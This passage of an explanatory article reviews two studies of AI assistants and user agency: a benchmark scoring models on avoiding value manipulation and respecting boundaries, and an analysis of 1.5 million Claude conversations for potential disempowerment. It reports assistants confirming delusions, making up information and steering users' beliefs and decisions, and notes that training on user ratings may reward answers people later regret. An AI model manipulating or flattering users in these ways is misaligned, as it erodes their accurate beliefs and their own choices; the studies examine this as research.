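Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest, at 25.1 per cent, on avoiding value manipulation. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Three of the Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5, are now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But they suggest that developers can't count on general improvements to make assistants support agency.

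What the scores measure is also debatable. If an exhausted user asks an assistant to choose between two jobs, the assistant scores higher for leaving the choice to her, but someone who accepts Sliwa's argument might think she had sensibly decided to take advice. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn developers against treating the scores as targets. They had 468 people grade some of the answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual graders' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while the o3 model's agreement with the human average was 0.58. Each test was a single exchange with an invented user, so it couldn't show what happened to anybody afterwards.

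Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They could rarely observe disempowerment directly, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it. For instance, a user might repeatedly ask whether her partner was a bad person and accept Claude's verdict without question.

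Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common where people were making personal decisions. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

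The researchers found signs of actual harm to users' beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to their actions in 0.018 per cent, but none to their value judgements. But they could detect harm only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted without her noticing would have nothing to report, so we would expect few detected cases whether such shifts were rare or common. Claude classified the conversations, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, although its ratings were usually close to those of human graders.

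In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people may want to defer, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring isn't always harmful. But if developers train assistants on such ratings, they may reward answers that people like at the time and would later regret. A water board could make the same mistake if it chose between systems by asking its members which one they found most satisfying to work with.
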